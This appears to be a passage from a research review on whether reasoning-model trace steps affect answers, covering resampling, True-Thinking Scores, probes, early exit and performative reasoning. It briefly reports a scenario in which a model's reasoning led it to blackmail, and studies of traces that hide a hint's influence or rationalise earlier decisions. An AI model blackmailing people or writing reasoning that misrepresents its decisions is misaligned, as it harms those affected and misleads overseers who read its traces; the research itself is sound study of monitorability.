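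Lee and colleagues found that suppression scores predict the edges in ReasoningFlow graphs little better than the distance between sentences does. Distance might also explain some of the correlation between suppression scores and resampling, if neighbouring sentences tend to have larger effects on each other by both measures.

Suppression can also miss a real dependence when the same information appears elsewhere in the trace. In the 66666 trace, the model repeats 419,430 in the sentence right after it first gets that result, so the number is still available to it when the experimenter blocks the first occurrence.

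### The change in the chance of one answer

Du and colleagues look only at the answer that the trace eventually gave, and measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching it. They borrow the notion of advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text s before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. They estimate both by having the model continue the text 50 times from each point. In their geometry example, the step that raised the chance from about 52% to about 94% has an advantage of 0.42.

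Unlike the KL divergence, an advantage has a sign, which shows whether a sentence raised or lowered an answer's share. A sentence that lowers the share of 19 from 80% to 30% has a KL divergence of about 0.53, nearly the same as that of the sentence in the earlier example, which raised it from 30% to 80%. The KL divergence also responds to shifts among other answers. Suppose 19 stays at 50%, while 20 drops from 45% to 5% and 18 rises from 5% to 45%. The KL divergence is then about 0.88, but the advantage with respect to 19 is zero.

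Du and colleagues calculate that, with 50 continuations from each point, a comparison between two neighbouring points can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more in the worst case, and that detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 continuations from each point. They therefore assume that the chance stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. This lets them pool the results within each stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage is above 0.1 in either direction, and if they can locate the jump at that single step.

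For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, 1.8% of steps (paragraphs) were consequential with its long reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. The labels seem reliable. When Du and colleagues applied the method to half of the continuations, 97–99% of the steps it picked out also passed on the other half. The figure was 10–36% for a simpler test that compares each pair of neighbouring points.

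But the method is strict. In simulations, it found only about half of the jumps of 0.15 and three quarters of the jumps of 0.2. In real traces, it excludes about a quarter of the jumps that are large enough because it can't tie them to one step. If the chance of an answer climbs from 10% to 90% in twenty equal steps, each step has an advantage of only 0.04, and none meets the definition of consequential. On shorter simulated climbs, the method usually did label a step as consequential, wrongly crediting a gradual change to one step. The 1.8% therefore measures clear, sudden jumps, and the share of steps with some effect on the answer could be much higher.

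The small effects of individual sentences add up in some traces. Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a 14-billion-parameter model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model a prompt without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and had it continue 100 times from each point. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

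An advantage near zero can also mean that the model was going to write the step anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. It needs the value of each part, but it will work these out correctly from any point in the trace, so no single step changes its chance of success. They also derive how the advantage relates to a comparison with all the other steps the model could have written:

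A_other(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a at that point. Suppose the model writes a certain calculation 95% of the time, and reaches its eventual answer 90% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. Before the step, the chance is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The advantage is only 0.04, well below the threshold, but the comparison with other steps gives 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8.

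Du and colleagues consider the low advantage correct, because a step that was almost certain to occur adds no new information about the model's final answer. That is reasonable for finding turning points, but the 0.8 is the relevant number for testing whether the answer depends on the step. Only about five of 100 continuations would contain a different step, which is too few to estimate counterfactual importance reliably. Du and colleagues did not test the second formula on real traces, because it is difficult to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

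### The True-Thinking Score

Researchers can overwrite a step instead of waiting for the model to write a different one. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in two contexts in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. In the intact context, they leave the text before the step as the model wrote it. In the perturbed context, they change the numbers in all the earlier steps by small random amounts. In each context, they compare the original step with a version in which they shift every number up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

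After the step, they append "The final result is" and record how much probability the model gives to the answer that the full trace led to. The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

TTS = ½ × ( |C(intact context, original step) − C(intact context, altered step)| + |C(perturbed context, original step) − C(perturbed context, altered step)| ),

where C is the model's confidence in that answer.

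Sentence 7 of the invented trace in the first section, "Dropping the one leading zero leaves 20 − 1 = 19", can serve as an example, with made-up confidences. In the intact context, the model's confidence in 19 is 0.95 with the original sentence and 0.94 with an altered one ("leaves 21 − 3 = 17"), because the earlier sentences are enough to work out the answer. In the perturbed context, the earlier sentences no longer give the right numbers, and the confidences are 0.40 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. Testing only in the intact context would have given 0.01.

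Zhao and colleagues describe steps that score at or below 0.005 as decorative, which means that the two effects add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they found these shares of decorative steps:

| Model | Developer | Steps scoring at or below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Alibaba | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot AI | about 35% |
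| Nemotron3-Super-120B | Nvidia | nearly 30% |

High scores are rare, at least in smaller models. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps also alternate within the same trace, so one can't split a trace into a useful first part and a decorative second part.

One decorative step checks a trigonometry problem whose answer is cot x. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the check so that it no longer made sense, the model's confidence in cot x moved by less than one part in 100 billion in either context. But the question was intact in both contexts, and a capable model can probably simplify such an expression without any written steps. The low score shows that the model didn't depend on this check. The same kind of check could still affect the answer on a problem where the model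 needs its trace.

Early steps are at a disadvantage too. If the model can't yet give the answer at a given step, its confidence in the answer will be close to zero with either version of the step, so the score will be too. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher.

### Pruning the low scorers

If the decorative steps don't affect the answer, removing them shouldn't reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B by score, removed some of them, and had the model answer from the shortened traces. The model largely kept its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones.

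This shows that the score ranks steps sensibly, but it is weaker evidence that the model never needed the removed half. A plan is easy to remove without changing the answer once the trace contains the calculation it led to. If we deleted the proposal to convert to decimal from the 66666 trace but kept the conversion, the model would still answer 19, even though it might never have done the conversion without the proposal.

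A second experiment partly answers this objection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the text, and then had it write its own traces for new problems. Its average trace length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third (the paper gives 66%, which is roughly the share that remained), and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Training on traces that the model had written concisely from the start gave a similar length, 496 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%, so it matters which text is removed. The experiment supports a reduction of about a third on fairly easy problems, less than the half that Zhao and colleagues cut from finished traces.

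### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between steps it uses and steps it ignores. They took the model's internal activations at the end of each step, averaged them over steps scoring at least 0.9, and subtracted the average over steps scoring zero. The result is a direction in the space of activations. They could then add it to the activations of a chosen step, or subtract it, and see whether the model's answer changed. They ran two tests:

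- In the engagement test, the model gives the right answer although the experimenters have put errors into a step. They add the direction to that step. If the answer becomes wrong, they conclude that the model has started to use the step.
- In the disengagement test, a step with errors has led the model to a wrong answer. They subtract the direction. If the answer becomes right, they conclude that the model has stopped using the step.

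The table gives the percentage of cases on MATH in which the answer changed, at the layer where each method worked best. The control is a random direction of the same size. The researchers had found the directions on problems from another competition.

| Model | Engagement, random | Engagement, steered | Disengagement, random | Disengagement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
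| Llama, 8 billion | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |

The results for Qwen are strong in both tests. Steering was only slightly better than a random direction at making Llama ignore a step. Almost any disturbance to a misleading step seems to help the model recover, so the disengagement figures are less impressive than they look. Engagement is the more convincing test, although damage to the activations can also make an answer wrong, as the 21.5% for Nemotron suggests.

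Zhao and colleagues also tried steering on cases where the trace contained a correct check but the model ignored it and followed an earlier error. Steering towards the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. Adding the direction to a step also increased the model's attention to that step by 193% on average. These tests suggest that the score reflects a real difference in how these small models process a step. The 0.005 threshold for calling a step decorative may also be cautious, because a direction built from steps scoring up to 0.03, instead of high-scoring ones, had almost no effect. This suggests that the model treated those steps much like steps scoring zero.

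### Why the measures disagree

Redundancy is probably the most common reason a test misses a step that matters. The value 419,430 appears several times in the 66666 trace. If the experimenter changes one copy, the model can use another, so each copy looks unimportant even if removing them all would change the answer. The perturbed context in the True-Thinking Score corrects for copies before the step, and counterfactual++ importance corrects for copies the model writes afterwards. Neither removes the question, so a capable model may still be able to work out the value again from it.

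Changing the numbers in a plan also does little to alter the plan. "Maybe I can calculate the value of 66666 in decimal" is still a plan to convert to decimal if the number becomes 66668. If a plan has no numbers, Zhao and colleagues delete the sentence, but they then ask for the answer before the model has had a chance to carry out the plan. A plan is therefore almost certain to get a low True-Thinking Score. Resampling doesn't have this problem, which is one reason studies that use it tend to give planning more importance than studies that force an answer.

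A model seldom stops halfway through a calculation to announce a result, so a forced answer may not reflect what it would have concluded on its own. Sentences that an experimenter inserts are artificial too, so they raise the same concern. Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative. These sentences, which were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context, had effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model propose sentences at that point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

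Handwritten insertions and sentences the model generated itself differ only in their wording, since a model carries nothing over from one token to the next except the text. The model's own sentences presumably fit the preceding text and respond to a specific point in it. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there 24.5% of the time when it was handwritten, compared with 11.4% when it was the model's own. So if an experimenter writes "But I'm not sure" into a trace and the answer stays the same, we can't infer that the model's own doubts have no effect.

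Overwriting can also exaggerate the importance of a late statement of the answer, because the model may copy the altered number. By contrast, when Macar and colleagues used resampling in an experiment on job applications, they found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier text had already determined it.

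The next table gives the results we should expect for four kinds of step, based on how the measures work.

| Step | Forced answering | Counterfactual importance | Advantage | True-Thinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that puts the model on the right path | Near zero | High | High | Near zero |
| A necessary calculation that the model nearly always writes | High if it completes the answer | Hard to estimate | Near zero | High if it completes the answer |
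| A repeat of an earlier result | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Higher if the earlier copy is corrupted |
| A statement of the answer after commitment | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | High if the model copies the altered answer |

So neither headline figure measures the share of narration. Zhao and colleagues' 60% for Qwen3.6-35B probably includes plans that the model used and leaves out some late statements of the answer that the model didn't need. The 98% of steps that Du and colleagues do not count as consequential include small contributions and calculations that the model was bound to make. The steps most likely to be narration are those that score near zero both when the model rewrites them and when an experimenter overwrites them in either context. Neither paper applies both tests to the same traces, so the size of that group is unknown.

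## Text written after the answer has settled

Text written after commitment, the point where the model's answer settles, is an obvious place to look for narration. Reasoning models often write hundreds of tokens after this point, though estimates differ, partly because researchers detect commitment in different ways. A settled answer doesn't by itself show that the model could have stopped.

### Three ways to read an answer early

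Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of reading the answer from an unfinished trace. They used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. The three readouts work as follows:

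- They trained a probe to predict the model's final choice from its activations over all the text so far. The probe learns which tokens to give the most weight.
- They used forced answering and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four letters.
- They showed the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the model would choose. The monitor had instructions not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

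If the probe or the forced answer identifies the final choice well before the monitor can, the model already has a confident answer but is writing as if it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team works, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term does not imply deception.

The probe needs activations from the whole text to predict the answer accurately. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it predicted the final choice correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used the activations at only one token was correct 31.9% of the time, and the full probe trained on random labels was correct 28.2% of the time.

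One question asks what people meant by "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end. These traces contain some backtracking, but less than the others. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured B until step 38, when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. Both the text and the probe then switched to C.

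### The performativity rate

To compare whole sets of traces, Boppana and colleagues plot the accuracy of each readout against the position in the trace. They fit a smooth curve to each plot and compare the slopes at every twentieth of the trace:

performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |.

If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.60 per trace, so the rate is about 0.45. A rate near zero means each stretch of text adds about as much to the probe's accuracy as to the monitor's.

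| Model | Test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Both models can answer many MMLU-Redux questions from the start, but they usually need several steps of reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the harder test. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is almost never performative on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS's rate of performative reasoning is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

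The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, and their average accuracy was lower on GPQA-Diamond, at 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. A probe that misses early answers makes a trace look less performative than it is. However, forced answering, which needs no training, gives almost the same result for DeepSeek-R1. A more basic limitation is that the rate compares slopes, so it would be zero if the probe were 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout the trace.

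### Stopping at commitment

If a model doesn't need the text after commitment, it should be possible to stop there without losing accuracy. In early exit, Boppana and colleagues end the trace as soon as the probe's confidence passes a threshold, and use the probe's choice as the answer. The paper's headline figures are savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The more detailed figures from Goodfire show a smaller saving on MMLU-Redux:

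| Model | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as % of accuracy with full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The DeepSeek-R1 rows use a threshold of 95%. With a threshold of 80%, early exit on GPQA-Diamond saves 50% of tokens and keeps 97% of the accuracy.

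Keeping 96.7% of the accuracy still means 30% more errors for a model that normally gets 90% of questions right, because its accuracy falls to 87%. Some of these extra errors may be answers the model would have corrected later in the trace, and others may be cases where the probe misread the model's choice.

### Asking for an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning trace and recorded when the answer last changed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

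These averages combine very different tasks. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results when Datta and colleagues ignore changes that last only a few sentences.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 | 43.1% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 44.7% |
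| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 56.6% |

So the answer changed in about three quarters of mathematics queries. The token counts seem to cover only queries where the answer changed, because the shares would otherwise be higher. If so, the figure for choosing a tool comes from only about 12 traces, but it counts as much toward the 760-token average as each of the other figures.

Datta and colleagues also used harder tests. Text after the last change of answer made up 59.8% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 32.9% on the 2026 AIME, or 16.4% on the AIME if brief changes are counted too. The share was highest, at 67.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Accuracy on that test was 5.2%, so most of the settled answers were wrong. A model can stop changing its answer because further reasoning produces nothing better, as well as because it has found the correct answer.

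The last change in the answer is also much easier to find afterwards than to recognise at the time. Datta and colleagues trained a probe on all four tasks to detect when Qwen3-4B could stop. In mathematics, stopping early lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when it saved 502 tokens per query, but by 19.2 points when it saved 1,048.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, then looked in each remaining trace for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. With gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence that produced the largest increase came after 43–68% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, but often after only 13–23% for Google's Gemma 4 26B. So even a model that needs its trace may write most of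 it after the decisive step.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the decisive sentence and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered numbers only in the later text. The model kept its original answer in the following shares of runs:

| Numbers altered | In the text up to the decisive sentence | In the later text |
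|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because the model still had the intact earlier text in the second condition and had no intact text in the first. The answer also changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were altered, which suggests that the later text does have some influence. Some of these changes probably come from the model copying altered statements of the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that small models reading a finished trace tend to follow a stated answer over the steps that led to it.

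### Comparing commitment with the written answer

The largest count of text after commitment comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including ordinary chat models as well as reasoning models, on seven benchmarks. Their method doesn't need a trained probe. At the end of each step, they apply the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability for every possible next token. They then proceed as follows:

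1. They count the model as committed at that step if the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3.
2. They check whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far.
3. They count the step as a match if both are true or neither is.

On average, 61.9% of steps matched. The figure ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and benchmark.

Li and colleagues ran five detectors on the mismatches and got 168,302 detections. A step can set off more than one detector. Of these detections, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, where the text continues although the model has already committed to an answer. Another 19.9% were sudden changes in the internal signal that the text did not reflect, and 15.5% were confident disagreements between the signal and the text.

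They tested the confabulated steps in two ways. First, they took 2,088 traces in which only this detector had fired strongly, cut each one at the confabulated step with the strongest signal, and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same traces at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. They argue that cutting there would have lowered accuracy if the model had needed these steps. But they had chosen the step where the correct answer had the highest probability, so high accuracy was likely anyway. They also didn't compare these cuts with the finished trace, which would have shown how much the remaining text affected accuracy. On the MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond benchmarks, the advantage over a nearby cut disappeared.

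In the second test, they kept the whole trace but replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the models make little use of the wording of confabulated steps. But even replacing a random step had only a small effect, presumably because the rest of the trace usually contains the same information. The exception was PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

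The 58.0% probably overstates how much text follows commitment. The method tracks the probability of the correct answer, which is not always the answer the model has settled on. A mismatched step counts as confabulated if that probability changes by less than 0.02, even if it is close to zero throughout. Suppose a model working on the 66666 problem mentions the correct answer, 19, early on, then rejects it and settles on 20. Every later step is a mismatch, because 19 is in the text but has a low probability. If the probability stays low, these steps count as confabulated. If the model never mentions 19, every step is a match, even if the model had settled on 20 from the start.

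Two of the paper's results suggest that this matters in practice. A feature of Gemma 3 27B compresses the model's output probabilities, and all 5,880 of the model's mismatches were classified as confabulated. Without this model, the confabulated share is still 56.5%. About 85% of confabulated steps were in traces where the internal signal never led the written answer by two or more steps.

Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely. The correct answer had an average probability of 0.851, so the description fits these steps well, but they are less than 2% of the total. The model's answer didn't change during any of them, and Li and colleagues infer that the model wasn't really checking its work, because real checks would sometimes have led to a revision. This argument is close to circular, because a check that led to a revision would have moved the probability, and the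 step would then not have counted as confabulated.

### Whether an early answer makes the rest narration

Even if a probe predicts the final answer perfectly, the text that follows may still be deliberation, because the probe may be detecting which option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on an artificial task with several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same design at the position just before a small Qwen model first named a wrong candidate, using traces where it hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted the next candidate the model would name and was right 96.6% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

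But the pattern reversed when Han and colleagues used a probe like Boppana and colleagues' on Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces for multiple-choice knowledge questions. The probe for the final answer did much better than the probe for the next option mentioned. It beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, not the correct one. So Boppana and colleagues' probe is probably detecting the model's eventual answer. Han and colleagues caution that this doesn't tell us when the model committed to that answer.

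The early answer may also be only a strong guess. Suppose a forced answer gives B a probability of 60% at the start and 99% at the end. Datta and colleagues would count the whole trace as coming after the decision because the top choice never changed, even though the trace removed most of the model's doubt. Even a blind guess among four options would match the final answer a quarter of the time. In Datta and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 14.6 points when it had to answer without a trace, although two thirds of its answers never changed. Boppana and colleagues have stronger evidence here because they measure confidence as well as the top choice, and their probe's confidence closely matched how often it was right.

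Models do not always settle on an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports experiments with two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The correct answer was available after the first step for under 5% of the problems the models eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually over the following steps.

Later text can also protect against mistakes. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged and looks useless in that trace, but the same habit might catch an error in another. Goodfire makes the related point that continuing to reason may be rational for a confident model if accuracy is all that matters. Training that rewards only correct answers creates little incentive to stop at 95% confidence if another thousand tokens would raise it to 96%.

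To test whether the later text protects against mistakes, researchers could resample from the point where the model appears to commit to an answer, then count how often the answer changes and whether the changes are improvements. Boppana and colleagues point out that this would take a lot of compute for the largest models. Their early-exit results, a rough substitute, suggest that DeepSeek-R1's text after 95% confidence accounts for at most about 3% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and has no measurable effect on its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

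The case for narration is stronger when researchers can change the early decision and the text changes to match. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied whether reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool before they reason about it. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. Shifting the model's activations towards the opposite decision reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often justified the new choice. The low end suggests that the early signal is far from decisive in some settings. Where the shift did work, though, much of the text seems to have been a rationalisation of a choice that the written reasoning had not produced.

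### Hard tasks and the apparent conflict

Boppana and colleagues find that the text tracks the model's commitment to an answer more closely on hard questions. Li and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the share of steps where the two matched was lower when the trace improved accuracy more (r = −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). If both findings held generally, a trace would be more informative about the model's answer on hard questions, but least informative where it improved accuracy most.

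Li and colleagues' correlation depends on a single benchmark, ProsQA, which tests planning over a network of invented categories. Without it, the correlation is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. On ProsQA, models scored near zero without a trace and over 94% with one, and only about 27% of steps matched. Li and colleagues see this as the clearest case of a trace that is useful but uninformative about timing. But ProsQA questions normally offer two categories to choose from, so guessing should score about 50%. A score near zero suggests the models often failed to give an answer in the expected form. If so, the benefit of the trace is overstated.

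The two teams' results are compatible on GPQA-Diamond, which both used. On average, about 78% of steps matched on that benchmark, the highest share of Li and colleagues' seven. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the decisive sentence depended more on the model family than on the task, so difficulty is not the only influence.

A low performativity rate is also compatible with a lot of text after commitment. A model might write "so it must be B" halfway through its trace and spend the other half checking. The monitor and the probe would identify B at the same time, so the rate would be close to zero. This seems to happen on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 has a rate of 0.012 but early exit still saves a third of its tokens with no loss of accuracy. A reader can therefore often tell when DeepSeek-R1 has reached an answer on a hard question, but can't tell whether all the text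 after that point was necessary.

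## Planning and substantive inference

Planning and substantive inference make up most of a typical trace. In Li and colleagues' ThinkARM data, the three episode types closest to these categories (plan, analyze and implement) account for about 73% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens. These passages also look the most like deliberation. Experiments confirm that some of them affect the answer, but whether planning or inference matters more depends on the test, and much correct calculation has no measurable effect on the answer.

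### Where planning ends and inference begins

Lee and colleagues classify text as planning if it indicates what to do next, whether it is a strategy that governs hundreds of later steps or a label like "Numerator:" that introduces one line. They classify text as substantive inference only if it derives something new from earlier text, but the derivation can be obvious.

A workable test for borderline sentences is whether they give later steps a result to use, such as a number, an equation or a claim. An inference does, while a plan gives only an instruction. By this test, the midpoint-formula sentence that divided Lee and colleagues' annotators is planning, because a later step can carry it out but can't cite it for a point's coordinates. The annotator who chose reasoning also had a case, because the claim that the formula applies follows from the fact about the midpoint. If the sentence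 had also substituted numbers into the formula, it would have contained both planning and inference, and ReasoningFlow's rules would split it in two.

Plans can also contain unstated inferences. Early in the 66666 trace, the model proposes counting the hexadecimal digits and multiplying by four (sentence 3). This plan assumes that every digit contributes four binary digits to the total, and that mistaken assumption leads to the wrong answer of 20. The arithmetic that follows, 5 × 4 = 20, is correct. Conversely, GPT-4o labelled sentence 19 as computation, but it also serves as a plan for the next 13 sentences. It writes the number as a sum of powers of 16 without evaluating any of them. The label is still reasonable because the expression is new.

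### Why plans and calculations score high on different tests

Bogdan and colleagues compared the categories using two measures. Calculations changed the model's answers the most under forced answering. On counterfactual importance, which lets the model write something else and continue to the end, plans and expressions of uncertainty consistently scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

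The sample was small, at 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on an 8-billion-parameter model with the same problems and found the same pattern. This supports the finding, but both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they may share its tendencies.

The 66666 trace shows why the two results are compatible. As the model worked through the multiply-by-four method, its chance of ending on 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 12 already mentions converting the number and looking for a leading zero, but the chance rose sharply only at sentence 13, when the model proposed converting specifically to decimal. The calculations that follow reach 19 in sentence 41.

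The decimal method can't produce 19 without calculations like these. But once the model had chosen that method, nearly any continuation would have included them. If it had started with the smallest power of 16 instead of the largest, 6 × 65,536 would have appeared a few lines later. The next table illustrates this with made-up percentages.

| Text so far ends with | Answers "19" if forced to answer now | Ends on 19 if allowed to continue |
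|---|---|---|
| Sentence 12, doubt about 20 | 2% | 30% |
| Sentence 13, plan to convert to decimal | 2% | 85% |
| Sentence 40, last step before the result | 40% | 90% |
| Sentence 41, "19 bits" | 97% | 92% |

In the middle column, the plan changes nothing and the final calculation adds 57 points. In the last column, the plan adds 55 points and the calculation adds 2. A calculation can therefore be necessary for the answer even when the plan before it has already made the answer nearly certain. The real calculation did not quite settle the answer. The model went back to the conflict with 20 several times, and its continuations all ended on 19 only after sentence 73.

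Bogdan and colleagues' replacement sentences support this explanation. When the model rewrote a plan, the new sentence often differed in meaning and often in type, whereas a rewritten calculation was usually still a calculation and more often kept its meaning. Having fewer replacements with a different meaning also makes the importance scores for calculations less precise.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, problem setup comes near the start and has moderately high importance. Self-checking tends to come in the second half and has lower importance, and final answers have the lowest. In ThinkARM's traces, planning is most common early and then declines, while implementation peaks in the middle. An early sentence of any type has more chance to change the outcome because less has been decided. To separate the effect of timing from that of sentence type,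 researchers would need to compare plans and calculations at the same point in a trace, but Bogdan and colleagues plot only each category's average importance against its average position.

They also studied the model's attention, which is split across many parallel components called heads. Some of these, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Receiver heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. They seem to matter for reasoning. The model solved 64.1% of a set of problems normally, 27.7% after the researchers disabled the 512 heads with the most concentrated attention, and 37.3% after they disabled as many other heads in the same layers. But checks receive a lot of this attention and still have low counterfactual importance, so attention is weak evidence that a sentence determines the answer.

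### When a calculation decides the outcome

A plan determines the result only if the model carries it out reliably. On the problem of how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book, the incorrect trace has a sensible plan, which is to count the 4s and the 8s in each place. But the model finds 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. Because of this one miscount, it gets a total of 187 fours, subtracts 98 eights and arrives at 89 instead of 90.

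Calculations can also influence what comes next. In this trace, the subtraction that gives 89 raised the probability of six later sentences by 0.16 to 0.28 each. Those sentences question or recheck the result. Getting 89 led the model to remark that the difference seemed large.

Du and colleagues studied a larger set of traces. In correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B in its long reasoning mode, they found that computation and uncertainty management had the highest shares of consequential steps, meaning steps that clearly shift the chance of the final answer. These shares are rates within each category, so computation doesn't rank high merely because it is common.

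This seems to conflict with the low counterfactual importance of calculations, but the two studies differ in several ways that would favour calculations in Du and colleagues' results:

- Their measure gives little credit to a plan that the model was likely to propose anyway. The same plan can score high with Bogdan and colleagues, who exclude continuations that repeat it.
- Their steps are paragraphs. When a paragraph announces a method and then applies it, one label has to cover both, and the plan's effect may go to computation.
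- Their model has 1.7 billion parameters, against 14 billion. A smaller model probably makes more slips, so whether it gets a calculation right is less predictable.

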